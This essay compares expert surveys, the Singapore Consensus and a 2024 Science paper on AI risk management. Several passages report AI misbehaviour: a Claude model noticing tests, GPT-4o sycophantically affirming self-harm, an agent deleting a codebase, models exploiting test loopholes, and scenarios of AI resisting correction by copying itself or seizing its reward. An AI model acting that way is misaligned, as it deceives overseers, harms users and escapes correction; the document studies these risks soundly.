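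Unlearning, the removal of specific harmful knowledge from a trained model, came last. Experts who commented thought the technique was too new and doubted that anyone could cleanly remove knowledge as entangled as a model's biases. Some also worried that users could recover what had been removed. Harmlessness training, which uses human feedback and similar methods to teach a model not to behave unsafely, did little better, even though it was routine at the leading companies by 2024. Experts generally had more faith in measures that let outsiders check a company's work than in measures that change the model itself, with filtering the main exception.

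### Choosing ten measures out of 27

An agreement scale lets a respondent give all 27 measures the top rating. Limiting the respondent to ten, a method called forced choice, separates measures that an agreement scale leaves tied.

The published percentages for the top-ten lists add up to almost exactly 1,000%, so nearly everyone seems to have used all ten choices. If they had chosen at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists (10 divided by 27). Audits appeared on 64%, well above this baseline, and unlearning on 9%, far below it. Vetted researchers' advanced access to models appeared on 39%, which is close to the baseline.

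That last result is surprising given the ratings. Averaged over the four risks, 76% of experts thought advanced access would be effective, and 77% thought audits would be. Advanced access also had the fourth-highest average rating of the 27 measures. But 49 people put audits in their top ten, and only 30 included advanced access. The most likely reason is that both measures let outsiders examine a model closely, so someone who has already chosen audits gains less by adding advanced access.

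Prohibiting high-stakes uses showed the opposite pattern, with one of the four lowest average ratings (51%) but the sixth most selections. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts may think it works better alongside other measures. This is plausible, since a company can't enforce a ban without knowing who its customers are. They also caution that the survey was complicated and that some of these shifts may be inconsistent answers. Inconsistency could explain small shifts, but probably not a 19-person gap between two measures with nearly equal ratings.

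Whistleblower protection was the third most popular choice, with 41 votes, but it wasn't among the 50 items in the 2023 survey. A practice can therefore be missing from one list and near the top of the next even if experts haven't changed their minds.

In a forced choice, leaving a measure out isn't a vote against it, so the 27 people who didn't choose audits may well have wanted them too. The results also depend on how finely the researchers divide up the options. The 27 measures included four ways of letting outsiders scrutinise a model or its testing: audits, assessment of a company's tests, and two kinds of access for researchers. On average, respondents used 1.8 of their ten choices on these four. If the researchers had combined them into one measure, most people would probably have chosen it, and respondents would have had more choices left for other measures.

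The researchers used judgement as well as a count to choose the eight priorities. They say that more than 40% of respondents chose each of the eight and more than 50% rated each one effective against every risk. Two other measures also meet both thresholds: devoting a significant share of staff and computing power to safety, and releasing powerful models in stages. Each was on 31 lists, while filtering, the lowest of the eight priorities, was on 32. Support differs clearly between audits and unlearning, but hardly at all between the bottom of the priority list and the measures just below it.

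The paper's finding that at least 91% of experts thought each measure was technically feasible is weaker than it sounds, because nobody rated feasibility directly. Respondents could mark a measure "not feasible" instead of rating its effectiveness, and the researchers counted everyone who didn't as believing it was feasible, apparently including those who answered "I don't know". The option also covered only gaps in scientific or technical understanding, so an expert who thought a measure was technically possible but that no company would pay for it had no reason to choose it. Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and several were sceptical, for instance about whether anyone can assess a model's risks before training it.

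### What should a threshold measure, and who should set it?

In that survey, 45% of the top-ten lists included thresholds for intolerable risk. Like "extensive measures" in 2023, a threshold for extra precautions is easy to support when its details are left unspecified. In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues worked with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to ask experts about those details. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other researchers, and 44% took part. About a quarter of the respondents who named a sector worked for public bodies, whereas nobody in the 2023 survey had ticked "government".

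The researchers described four types of threshold. A training compute threshold depends on how much computation was used to train a model. A capability threshold depends on what the model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. A red line marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A risk threshold depends on the probability and severity of harm.

On the same scale from -2 to 2 as in the 2023 survey, respondents on average agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47) and enforceable (1.46). Schuett and colleagues admit that "future-proof" has two meanings. They meant that somebody should update the thresholds often, but a respondent could easily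 have thought it meant that the thresholds should survive technological change without an update. An expert could have agreed with either of these nearly opposite requirements.

Support was much less even when the researchers asked what thresholds should be based on and who should set them:

| Statement | M |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
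| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| There should be training compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set them | -0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | -0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them for now, and governments later | -1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set them | -1.43 |

Of the 98 statements, the one on training compute divided experts the most. Compute is easy to measure, and a regulator can know it before a model exists. The EU's AI Act already treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. But a company that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally dangerous model and stay under the limit. Experts mostly agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system is too risky (1.20). They were less sure about using it to decide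 which systems need a closer look (0.68), which is roughly what the EU does.

The experts agreed mainly on who should not set thresholds. They firmly rejected leaving the decision to companies and mildly rejected leaving it to governments. They liked the idea of a panel that included both, along with academics, civil society and affected people. But a panel partly postpones the question, because somebody still has to decide when its members disagree. When the researchers proposed that governments might set outer limits and companies choose their own thresholds within them, the mean rating was almost exactly zero.

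Similarly, experts strongly agreed that a company whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before release (mean 1.49), but they had no common view on whether exceeding the threshold should automatically block the release (mean 0.00). The lack of support for an automatic block is reasonable, because current methods for estimating risk are poor and an automatic rule would act on their errors.

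In 2023, almost everyone agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The thresholds survey's answers about pausing explain some of that near-unanimity. The mean was 1.27 for pausing when a system crosses a red line, and 0.83 for pausing when a system exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place. It was only 0.50 for the general idea that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause, which was the second most divisive statement. Support was highest for red lines, which are unacceptable to cross by definition, so there isn't much room to argue for carrying on. The phrase "sufficiently dangerous" also implies that carrying on would be unacceptable.

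Experts' views on audits also varied more when the statements gave more detail. Experts supported having accredited third parties check whether systems exceed thresholds (mean 1.28), but the mean fell to 0.46 when the statement also allowed unaccredited auditors. State agencies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79) scored between the two. The 2023 item on third-party audits didn't specify auditors' qualifications.

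Private-sector respondents were less supportive of several proposals. They leaned slightly against using compute to pick out systems for scrutiny (-0.17, compared with 0.79 for everyone else), and they also leaned against separate thresholds for freely downloadable models (-0.42, compared with 0.52). They agreed that a company that exceeds a capability threshold should notify an independent public body, but less strongly than other respondents did (0.50, compared with 1.33). These comparisons may involve very few people. The published means are all multiples of 1/12 for the private sector and 1/33 for everyone else, which suggests that the researchers compared about 12 people with 33. The researchers also published only the statistically significant differences, and with 98 statements, a few such differences would appear by chance.

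No survey statement addressed whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the impression that they are, and some participants questioned that in the comment boxes. A public consultation on the OECD's website, which ran from late July to the start of October 2024, gave people more freedom to write what they liked. It attracted 45 participants, at least three of whom also took the survey. Twenty-five of the 45 argued that compute is an imperfect measure of risk, and 26 that it should only be used alongside other thresholds. Fourteen suggested basing thresholds on how a system is used and how many people it reaches. The survey had four predefined threshold types, three of which describe the model itself, so that idea was easy to miss there.

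### Asking for disagreement, and asking who is responsible

Ojanen and colleagues ran a policy Delphi on European AI governance that was designed to look for disagreement. In the first round, respondents ranked issues by importance, a stricter form of forced choice than picking ten out of 27. Some complained that this was difficult because they considered many of the options equally important. The researchers dropped the ranking questions and went back to rating scales for the second round. Forced choice always produces an order, even when the experts don't have one, whereas some ties on an agreement scale reflect options that experts do consider equal.

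Although the study looked for disagreement, its respondents reached consensus on one point. They thought that whether European AI regulation stays useful as the technology changes will depend more on how well authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical details or scope. Respondents to the survey by Uuk and colleagues had to assume a competent regulator. If the European panel is right, they were assuming the very thing that will decide whether the measures work. However, 13 of the 19 people in the panel's second round were academics or worked for non-profits and think tanks.

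*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger Delphi study, led by researchers associated with MIT in late 2025. Over three rounds, 272 experts gave their views on 24 risks. The study was about risks rather than practices, but it also compared rating with choosing. When experts rated the severity of risks within their own expertise from 1 to 5, the top five were practically tied, with means between 3.44 and 3.49. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% of them chose AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, and between 21% and 24% chose each of four other risks. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the top concerns and twentieth by severity. The groups answering the two questions weren't the same, which may explain some of the difference in results, but clearly no single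 risk dominated.

The experts did agree on who should deal with the risks. They rated seven groups for each risk from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"), considering who ought to act, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had the same for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly had medians of 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. The researchers conclude on MIT's page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that voluntary action by developers isn't enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. The panel didn't vote on that argument.

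Saeri and colleagues also asked experts what would happen if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. With such efforts, the experts' average estimate of the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 fell from about 22% to 12%. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers deliberately left the efforts undefined, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another strict licensing. It is therefore unclear which practices the experts were counting on.

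Experts didn't have to choose between developers and governments when rating responsibility. They could give both a 5, even though the label for 5 was "primarily responsible", and many evidently did. One participant thought governments had extreme responsibility, "even more than private companies", while another emphasized the companies "upstream". Experts also didn't have to say which should act first, or what a company should do while waiting for government rules.

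## How was the Singapore Consensus written, and what does it put first?

More than 100 people commented on a draft of each edition of the Singapore Consensus, but unlike the surveys, it has no scores. It lists scientific problems for researchers to solve, such as how to test a model that can detect when it is being tested, whereas most survey items were practices for companies to adopt.

### How the writers produced the two editions

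The first edition came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight academics wrote a consultation draft and sent it to all participants. The committee included Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec AI institute Mila, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the committee updated the text over several rounds.

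The draft synthesized existing documents. The main one was the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, which Bengio chairs and about 30 governments back. That report covers what scientists know, and the Singapore Consensus was meant to add an agenda for what they should find out. Song and colleagues also drew on at least 13 other research agendas and overviews of the field, including documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. As in the 2023 survey, the source material therefore included some of the leading companies' own ideas before any participant had commented.

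The second edition followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, again with more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. All eight members of the original committee returned. Six people joined them, including Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev were the lead writers. The committee and the participants commented on the update much as before, and it came out in July 2026.

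Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to both editions. People from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the second, though none of those companies appears in the first edition's list of names. Both editions carry a disclaimer that contributors speak in their individual capacities and that their views don't necessarily reflect those of their employers (Bengio et al., 2026). The disclaimer probably made it easier to bring these people together, but it also means that their participation doesn't commit their employers to anything.

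### What can a reader infer about one item?

On the conference page, Song and colleagues describe the first edition as a living document open to new views and say the organisers wanted it to demonstrate "substantial consensus". But neither year's team reports a vote or a score in describing its method, and the published editions don't include the participants' comments.

An item's place in the text therefore doesn't show that most contributors think it is important, or even know much about it. A specialist in chip security may have nothing to say about how chatbots affect vulnerable users, and readers can't tell that silence from approval.

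Bengio and colleagues write in the conclusion to the second edition that they found a high level of agreement on priorities, but also that contributors don't all agree on how to prioritise the research. Both statements can be true if nearly everyone thought the topics belonged on the list but people disagreed about their order. In that case, the list would be little help to a funder who can afford only three projects and has to choose among them.

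Contributors can also support the same topic for opposite reasons. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on whether people could lose control of AI systems within the next several years, which some experts consider implausible and others consider likely. Both groups can favour research on how to measure the risk, since each may expect the results to prove its view right.

Comparing the two editions gives some of the best clues about support. The 2025 edition said that techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, "uniquely allow for assessments of internal model cognition". The 2026 edition said it was unclear how much unique, practical value these techniques offer. The 2025 edition also had a separate section on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to check whether safety methods can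 find it, and cited a survey that found the area neglected. The 2026 edition has no such section. Participants may have lost interest in the topic, or the writers may have needed the space for AI agents, but we can't tell which without scores.

### What the list contains

The 2026 edition has four parts: assessing the risks of an AI system, developing it, controlling it once it is running, and preparing society for failures.

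Several problems in risk assessment explain why a company's test results can mislead. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude in 2026 and found that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the results weren't reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. Researchers therefore need tests that a model can't tell apart from ordinary use. They also need better estimates of the worst a model could do, because it could behave worse than it did in any test. For example, OpenAI's tests in April 2025 failed to detect that GPT-4o had become so eager to agree with users that it affirmed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

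In this part, Bengio and colleagues also ask for secure systems for third-party audits, which would ideally be blind on both sides. The auditor could examine a model without being able to copy it, and the company couldn't see which tests the auditor ran, so it couldn't prepare the model for them. They think such systems are possible, but somebody has to build them and work out how much access each kind of test requires.

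The part on development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it to match, and verify that it does. Much of this is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can put a filter in front of a model it runs itself, but a user who has downloaded a model can remove the filter. One response is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The Singapore Consensus cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than methods applied after training did. Researchers still don't know which other abilities this works for.

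A second response is unlearning, which came last in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. The Singapore Consensus agrees that it works badly at present, but treats this as a reason to study it. It reports that even the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining by an attacker. An expert can consistently reject unlearning as a safeguard for companies to use now and still support research grants for it, because a technique that doesn't work yet may be worth studying.

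Control is about monitoring systems while they run and intervening when they misbehave.

Societal resilience, a subsection of control in 2025, now has equal standing with the other three parts. Bengio and colleagues made the change because growing numbers of incidents had convinced them that prevention wasn't enough. This part includes research on how to patch newly found software flaws faster, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and set up shared reporting of incidents. It also includes measuring how far AI companies have automated their own research. Bengio and colleagues note that even basic figures are missing, such as how research effort divides between people and AI, and whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated work on capabilities.

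### The priorities for 2026

The executive summary picks out three research priorities as critical in light of the past year:

- **Misuse.** Researchers should find ways to prevent and withstand AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks, and the production of sexual abuse material. New models had raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.
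- **Open-weight models.** By common benchmarks these were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. Their users can remove safeguards, so researchers need ways to make the models themselves safer, to track them, and to limit the damage when prevention fails.
- **AI that resists oversight.** Some models recognise tests or exploit loopholes in them, and companies increasingly use AI to check other AI. Researchers need tests and safeguards that still work under these conditions, and ways to verify the AI systems that do the checking.

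These are broad enough to cover much of the main report. In a separate note for policymakers, Bengio and colleagues list about 35 of the most urgent research directions, some of which overlap, across seven policy areas ranging from cyber misuse to mental health. Bengio and colleagues don't rank the areas or give a budget, and nothing in the note would help someone choose between, say, measuring the effects of chatbots on mental health and testing open-weight models for misuse.

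The note's section on child safety describes the science as fairly mature. The main needs there are common standards, wider adoption, and safeguards that users can't easily remove, rather than more research.

### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 meeting also produced a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. An agent can act on other systems directly, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone notices. In July 2025, for example, an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.

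The companion report is closer to the surveys than the main report is, because it recommends practices. It sets out ten principles:

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give the agent only the permissions that its current task requires |
| Traceable identity | Give each agent an identity that others can verify, showing who authorised it |
| Auditability | Keep records of the agent's actions that reveal any tampering |
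| Validated deployment | Test the agent before release, then release it in phases |
| Adversarial resilience | Attack the agent and check the components it depends on to find weaknesses |
| Multi-agent stability | Work out how errors spread and build up among agents |
| Runtime assurance | Compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline as it runs, and contain it if it drifts |
| Interruptibility | Build stop switches that the agent can't disable, and ways to undo its actions |
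| Legibility | Let operators follow the agent's reasoning and steps |
| Human oversight | Require a person's approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions |

Bengio and colleagues looked for principles that several organisations had independently adopted or recommended, and treated these as signs of convergence. The "consensus" is therefore based partly on agreement between documents. Conference participants and other experts then reviewed the text.

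Least privilege has some of the strongest support. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and China's industry ministry both recommend it, and the US body for AI standards suggests graded levels of trust for agents' tools. OpenAI's coding agents start with no network access and can edit files only in the active workspace. Anthropic's engineers argue that an agent needs limits on both files and network access, because a compromised agent could use unrestricted access to either one to escape the limits on the other. The agreement is impressive because these organisations compete with each other or answer to rival governments, but they also read one another's guidance, so it may be less independent than it looks. Company documents of this kind also show only that a practice is feasible and popular, not how many accidents it prevents.

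The writers describe their findings as exploratory and acknowledge that the practices and evidence behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity. Some principles are easy to put into practice with existing tools, but those that concern groups of agents, or the chain of suppliers behind an agent, are still subjects of research. A table that gives each principle an equal row hides these differences.

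They also divide up the work, which the 2023 survey didn't need to do because it addressed all its items to labs. To apply least privilege, developers should limit an agent's permissions to those its task requires, the organisations that deploy it should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud companies should supply isolated environments to run it in. With an open-source agent, the developer can't enforce any limits after release, so much of the responsibility passes to whoever installs it.

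### Can rivals afford to share safety research?

Both editions argue that competing companies and countries should cooperate in "areas of mutual interest". Song and colleagues define these as research products and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. Their example is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. A crash can make passengers nervous about flying in general, and a serious AI incident could likewise turn the public against every developer. Sharing ways to prevent incidents would therefore help all developers without giving any of them much of an advantage.

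In 2026 the definition became research and information that developers can collaborate on with minimal downside. This is a weaker claim, since a company may have little to lose from sharing something and still see no reason to share it.

The argument works well for some of the examples. Filters that remove bioweapon protocols or child sexual abuse material from training data are easy to share, and no company gains from keeping that material in. Pooled incident reports are similar, and the closest parallel to what aircraft makers do. The argument also works well for hardware that lets a company prove what it is running without revealing its secrets, because rivals could then check that everyone is keeping to an agreement.

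It works less well for safety research that also makes AI more capable, and the writers provide several examples of this themselves:

- **Reliable agents.** In the note for policymakers, Bengio and colleagues describe progress here as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Worries about reliability and security are holding back sales of agents, so a company that finds a good defence against hijacking has something to sell and a reason to keep it secret.
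- **Drawing out dangerous abilities.** A company may want to warn others that a new model could help criminals. But Song and colleagues caution that methods for eliciting *more* dangerous abilities from a model could be sensitive to share.
- **Supervising highly capable systems.** Bengio and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify work that has no net safety benefit. Methods that help people oversee very capable AI could also help companies build systems that people can no longer reliably monitor.

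Cooperation on these topics could still be worthwhile, but the case for it has to weigh the safety benefit against faster progress or a lost advantage. The aviation comparison doesn't help with that. It also leaves out that aircraft makers don't cooperate purely by choice, since regulators certify their planes and official investigators look into crashes. The Singapore Consensus does limit its claim, saying that research on managing risks is "often" an area of mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. It marks examples without trying to sort every topic, so a company would have to work out for itself whether to publish a particular result.

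### Leaving policy out

Both editions exclude policy research, and neither team explains why. Excluding it very likely made agreement easier. For example, a proposal to study how to measure a model's ability to assist a cyberattack places no burden on the companies whose staff comment on it, and doesn't require officials from different countries to accept each other's laws.

Bengio and colleagues list agreed risk thresholds among the needs common to every policy area, and ask researchers to develop practical ones. The contributors in Singapore could support that research without deciding who should set the thresholds or whether crossing one should block a release. The 2024 thresholds survey left both questions largely open.

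The Singapore Consensus clearly doesn't treat research as enough. It points out that the scientific community had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent them. It calls for stronger incentives, accountability and robust policies, and for more reporting by developers so that researchers have evidence to work with. It also argues that an adversarial race between powers isn't in the interest of any nation's population. So some policy got back into the text, but in terms general enough for supporters of either voluntary standards or licensing to accept.

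### A list built from ratings

A survey published in May 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supplies some of the scores that the Singapore Consensus lacks. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 technical topics in AI reliability and security. They note that earlier overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, didn't explicitly rank research directions.

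Respondents rated topics from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving a topic's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). Tractability was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25, so a topic had to do well on both to rank near the top.

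The researchers invited 515 people, most of whom had written relevant papers, and 53 rated at least one topic between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew about, which avoided uninformed answers but left few ratings per topic. The researchers dropped 29 topics that had two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability, leaving 76. The table shows the top six and four others relevant to the comparison with the Singapore Consensus.

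| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and similar traits | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
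| 5 | Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 6 | Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 67 | Targeted changes to model behaviour, including unlearning | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 4 |

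The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all gave it a 5. A fourth person rated its tractability but not its importance. If that person had answered "neutral" on importance, the topic would have fallen from first to joint fourth. The researchers say that they required an average of at least 4 on both scales for the published top 15, but two of the 15 miss this on tractability. The ratings for the sixth topic are more reliable, because 16 people answered each question and they disagreed less than on any other topic.

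The ranking also depends on the size of the hypothetical grant. Access control (restricting who and what can reach a model) tied for third on importance but came 44th overall because respondents doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, longer programmes for topics like this.

The two lists agree most clearly on testing. Tests for weapons-related, cyber and deceptive abilities all made the survey's top five, and the 2026 Singapore edition calls for harder cyber tests, studies of how much AI helps would-be bioweapon makers, and tests that work on models that hide their abilities. Both lists also give weight to interactions between multiple agents. Every survey topic on this subject came in the top 30, and about a year later the Singapore edition gave it its own section.

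The survey results and the 2026 Singapore Consensus are also similar on interpretability. In the survey, validating and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th, while analysing the features and circuits inside a model ranked 60th and was the second most divisive topic. The Singapore Consensus likewise calls for research into whether the newer techniques outperform simpler ones.

Some of this overlap arose because both teams drew on the same review of open problems, by Anwar and colleagues. The high ratings are better evidence, because respondents were free to give low ones. However, respondents may have favoured their own specialties, and the researchers couldn't check this because the survey was anonymous.

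Verifiable architectures, which aim to make AI safe by design, divided survey respondents more than any other topic. The 2025 Singapore edition had a whole section on guaranteed safety by design, and the 2026 edition still includes the idea but notes that current methods aren't practical for the most advanced systems. Both editions convey that the approach is immature, but neither mentions that experts disagree about whether it deserves funding.

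The survey's top-rated topic has a drawback that the ratings don't reflect. One respondent worried that better forecasts of new AI abilities could also speed up the development of dual-use AI, which might cancel out the safety benefit. The argument about mutual interest has the same problem.

Unlearning did badly as a research topic in the survey, as it had as a practice in 2024, though the survey grouped it with other ways of changing a model's behaviour and only four people rated its importance. The Singapore Consensus nevertheless includes it among its urgent directions for both biological security and open-weight models, possibly because open-weight models had become much more capable since the survey closed and few other safeguards still work after a model is downloaded.

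Methods for auditing were among the 29 topics with too few ratings for the survey to be useful, even though audits are a popular practice. Tests of how well AI can automate AI research also had too few, and the Singapore writers singled them out a year later as a pressing gap.

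## What do the scientists' joint papers and statements on extreme AI risk ask for?

The Singapore Consensus leaves out policy, but several of its writers have also put their names to texts that ask a great deal of governments and companies. The most detailed is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by 25 experts published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for a summit on AI safety. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) ask companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to make developers show that their systems are safe enough. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

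### From rapid progress to loss of control

Bengio and colleagues begin their argument with the speed of AI progress. Companies were racing to build general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds people in most cognitive work, and their spending on training the leading models was tripling every year. AI chips were also getting 1.4 times more cost-effective each year, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Multiplied together, these rates imply that the effective computing power behind the largest models was growing about tenfold a year. The figure for algorithms comes from research on computer vision, so it may not hold for language models. Bengio and colleagues see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. They don't predict a date, but they want people to take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical domains by the end of the 2030s.

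Companies were also trying to make AI autonomous, meaning able to pursue goals and act in the world. This is risky because developers can't fully specify what they want, and they train systems on an approximate measure of success in a limited range of situations. For instance, a system rewarded for high customer ratings might learn to pester people until they give it five stars. Criminals or hostile governments could also deliberately give a system harmful goals.

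The paper describes two ways in which people could then lose control. In one, an AI system resists correction by winning people's trust, acquiring money, exploiting security flaws or copying itself across servers as computer worms do. In the other, people hand over control. If AI becomes faster and cheaper than human staff, companies and armies that insist on checking its decisions may lose out to rivals that don't. This second route depends only on competition and cheap AI, so someone who doubts that an AI system would ever seek power can still find it worrying.

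Bengio and colleagues conclude that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They don't estimate either, and the claim is more convincing for some preparations than for others. Hiring government inspectors a few years too early wastes a modest amount of money, whereas halting a useful system could delay new medicines. Their plan partly deals with this by tying its strictest measures to what AI systems can do.

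### The requests

The paper lists nine research problems, five of which are about making AI reliably safe. Researchers need to learn how to oversee systems that can produce false but convincing answers, how to make systems behave predictably in new situations, and how to understand their inner workings. They also need ways to reduce bias and include the values of the many populations AI affects, and to prevent failures known so far only from theory or the lab, such as a system seizing control of its own reward signal. The other four problems are testing for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a system is inclined to use them, assessing risks to society as a whole, and defending against AI-assisted attacks.

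Only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, so Bengio and colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on these problems and on ethical use. This request is much more specific than the 2023 survey item about having "a significant fraction of employees" work on safety. But the paper doesn't define safety spending, so a company could count training that makes a chatbot polite and easier to sell. The paper describes a third as "comparable" to what companies spend on capabilities, although a company that spent the rest on capabilities would spend twice as much on them as on safety and ethical use.

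The scientists first ask governments for fast-acting expert agencies with far more money. The University of Oxford's press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the US Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The scientists also want regulators to protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, register the most advanced systems and monitor the use of supercomputers. Outside auditors should have on-site access from the start of a model's development, including permission to examine its internals and retrain it. Small, predictable models should be exempt from most of the paperwork.

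The plan centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within certain limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already write them. Bengio and colleagues want AI developers to carry the burden of proof because tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out. Governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, employ experts to check each case, and hold developers liable if their claims proved false.

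Some requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance could therefore support the same law. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict the systems' autonomy in key social roles, halt development and deployment, and require security that can withstand state-backed hackers. Until the laws are finished, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which specify the safety measures they will take if they find a particular dangerous capability.

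### What changed between the two versions

In October 2023, 24 of the 25 authors, including Bengio and Hinton, had posted an earlier version titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. It made many of the same requests in milder or vaguer terms.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research budgets | At least a third for safety and ethical use | The same |
| Research problems | Five | Nine |
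| Outside testing | Regulators get access before deployment | Auditors get on-site access from the start of development |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | Developers must make a safety case |
| Timing of rules | Standards depend on capabilities | Requirements tighten automatically at capability milestones |
| Response to worrying capabilities | Be ready to pause development | Be ready to halt development and deployment |
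| AI in key social roles | No specific limit | Be ready to restrict its autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues made some of these demands stricter in a revised preprint that same autumn. They called for companies to show that risks were acceptable, changed "pause" to "halt", and added the limit on autonomy. The *Science* version expanded the demand on companies into a full proposal for safety cases. The proposal relied on developers' evidence partly because of doubts that governments could quickly build the expertise to evaluate AI systems themselves.

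A few statements became milder. In 2023 the authors wrote that AI had no governance frameworks comparable to those for other technologies. By May 2024 they called AI's frameworks "far less developed" and credited China, the US, the EU and the UK with positive steps. They also dropped the statement that nobody would know how to make advanced autonomous AI safe if it were developed today. The replacement is hardly more reassuring, since it warns that technical work might not solve the problems in time and that "extreme governance measures" would be needed if safety remained too difficult.

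### A consensus paper about a lack of consensus

Stuart Russell, one of the authors, calls the article he published with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in *Science* "a consensus paper by leading experts" in the University of Oxford's press release. But the article's abstract reports "a lack of consensus" about how to manage the risks. The abstract in the authors' own copy also includes the words "consensus paper", which the *Science* version omits.

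Both descriptions can be accurate, since 25 people can agree on a question that divides everyone else. Co-authorship shows that these 25 accepted the text, and it is stronger evidence of their views than a signature on an open letter, because authors have to defend what they publish. It doesn't show how many people declined to join or what a typical AI researcher thinks. Many of the machine-learning researchers who wanted more priority for safety in the 2019 survey could still think that spending a third of the budget on it is absurd.

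People listed as authors may not have approved the final text. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, one author was asked about including a co-author, apparently Kahneman, who died before publication. The author replied that including him was probably the standard choice, especially since, as far as they could remember, nobody else had approved the final edits either.

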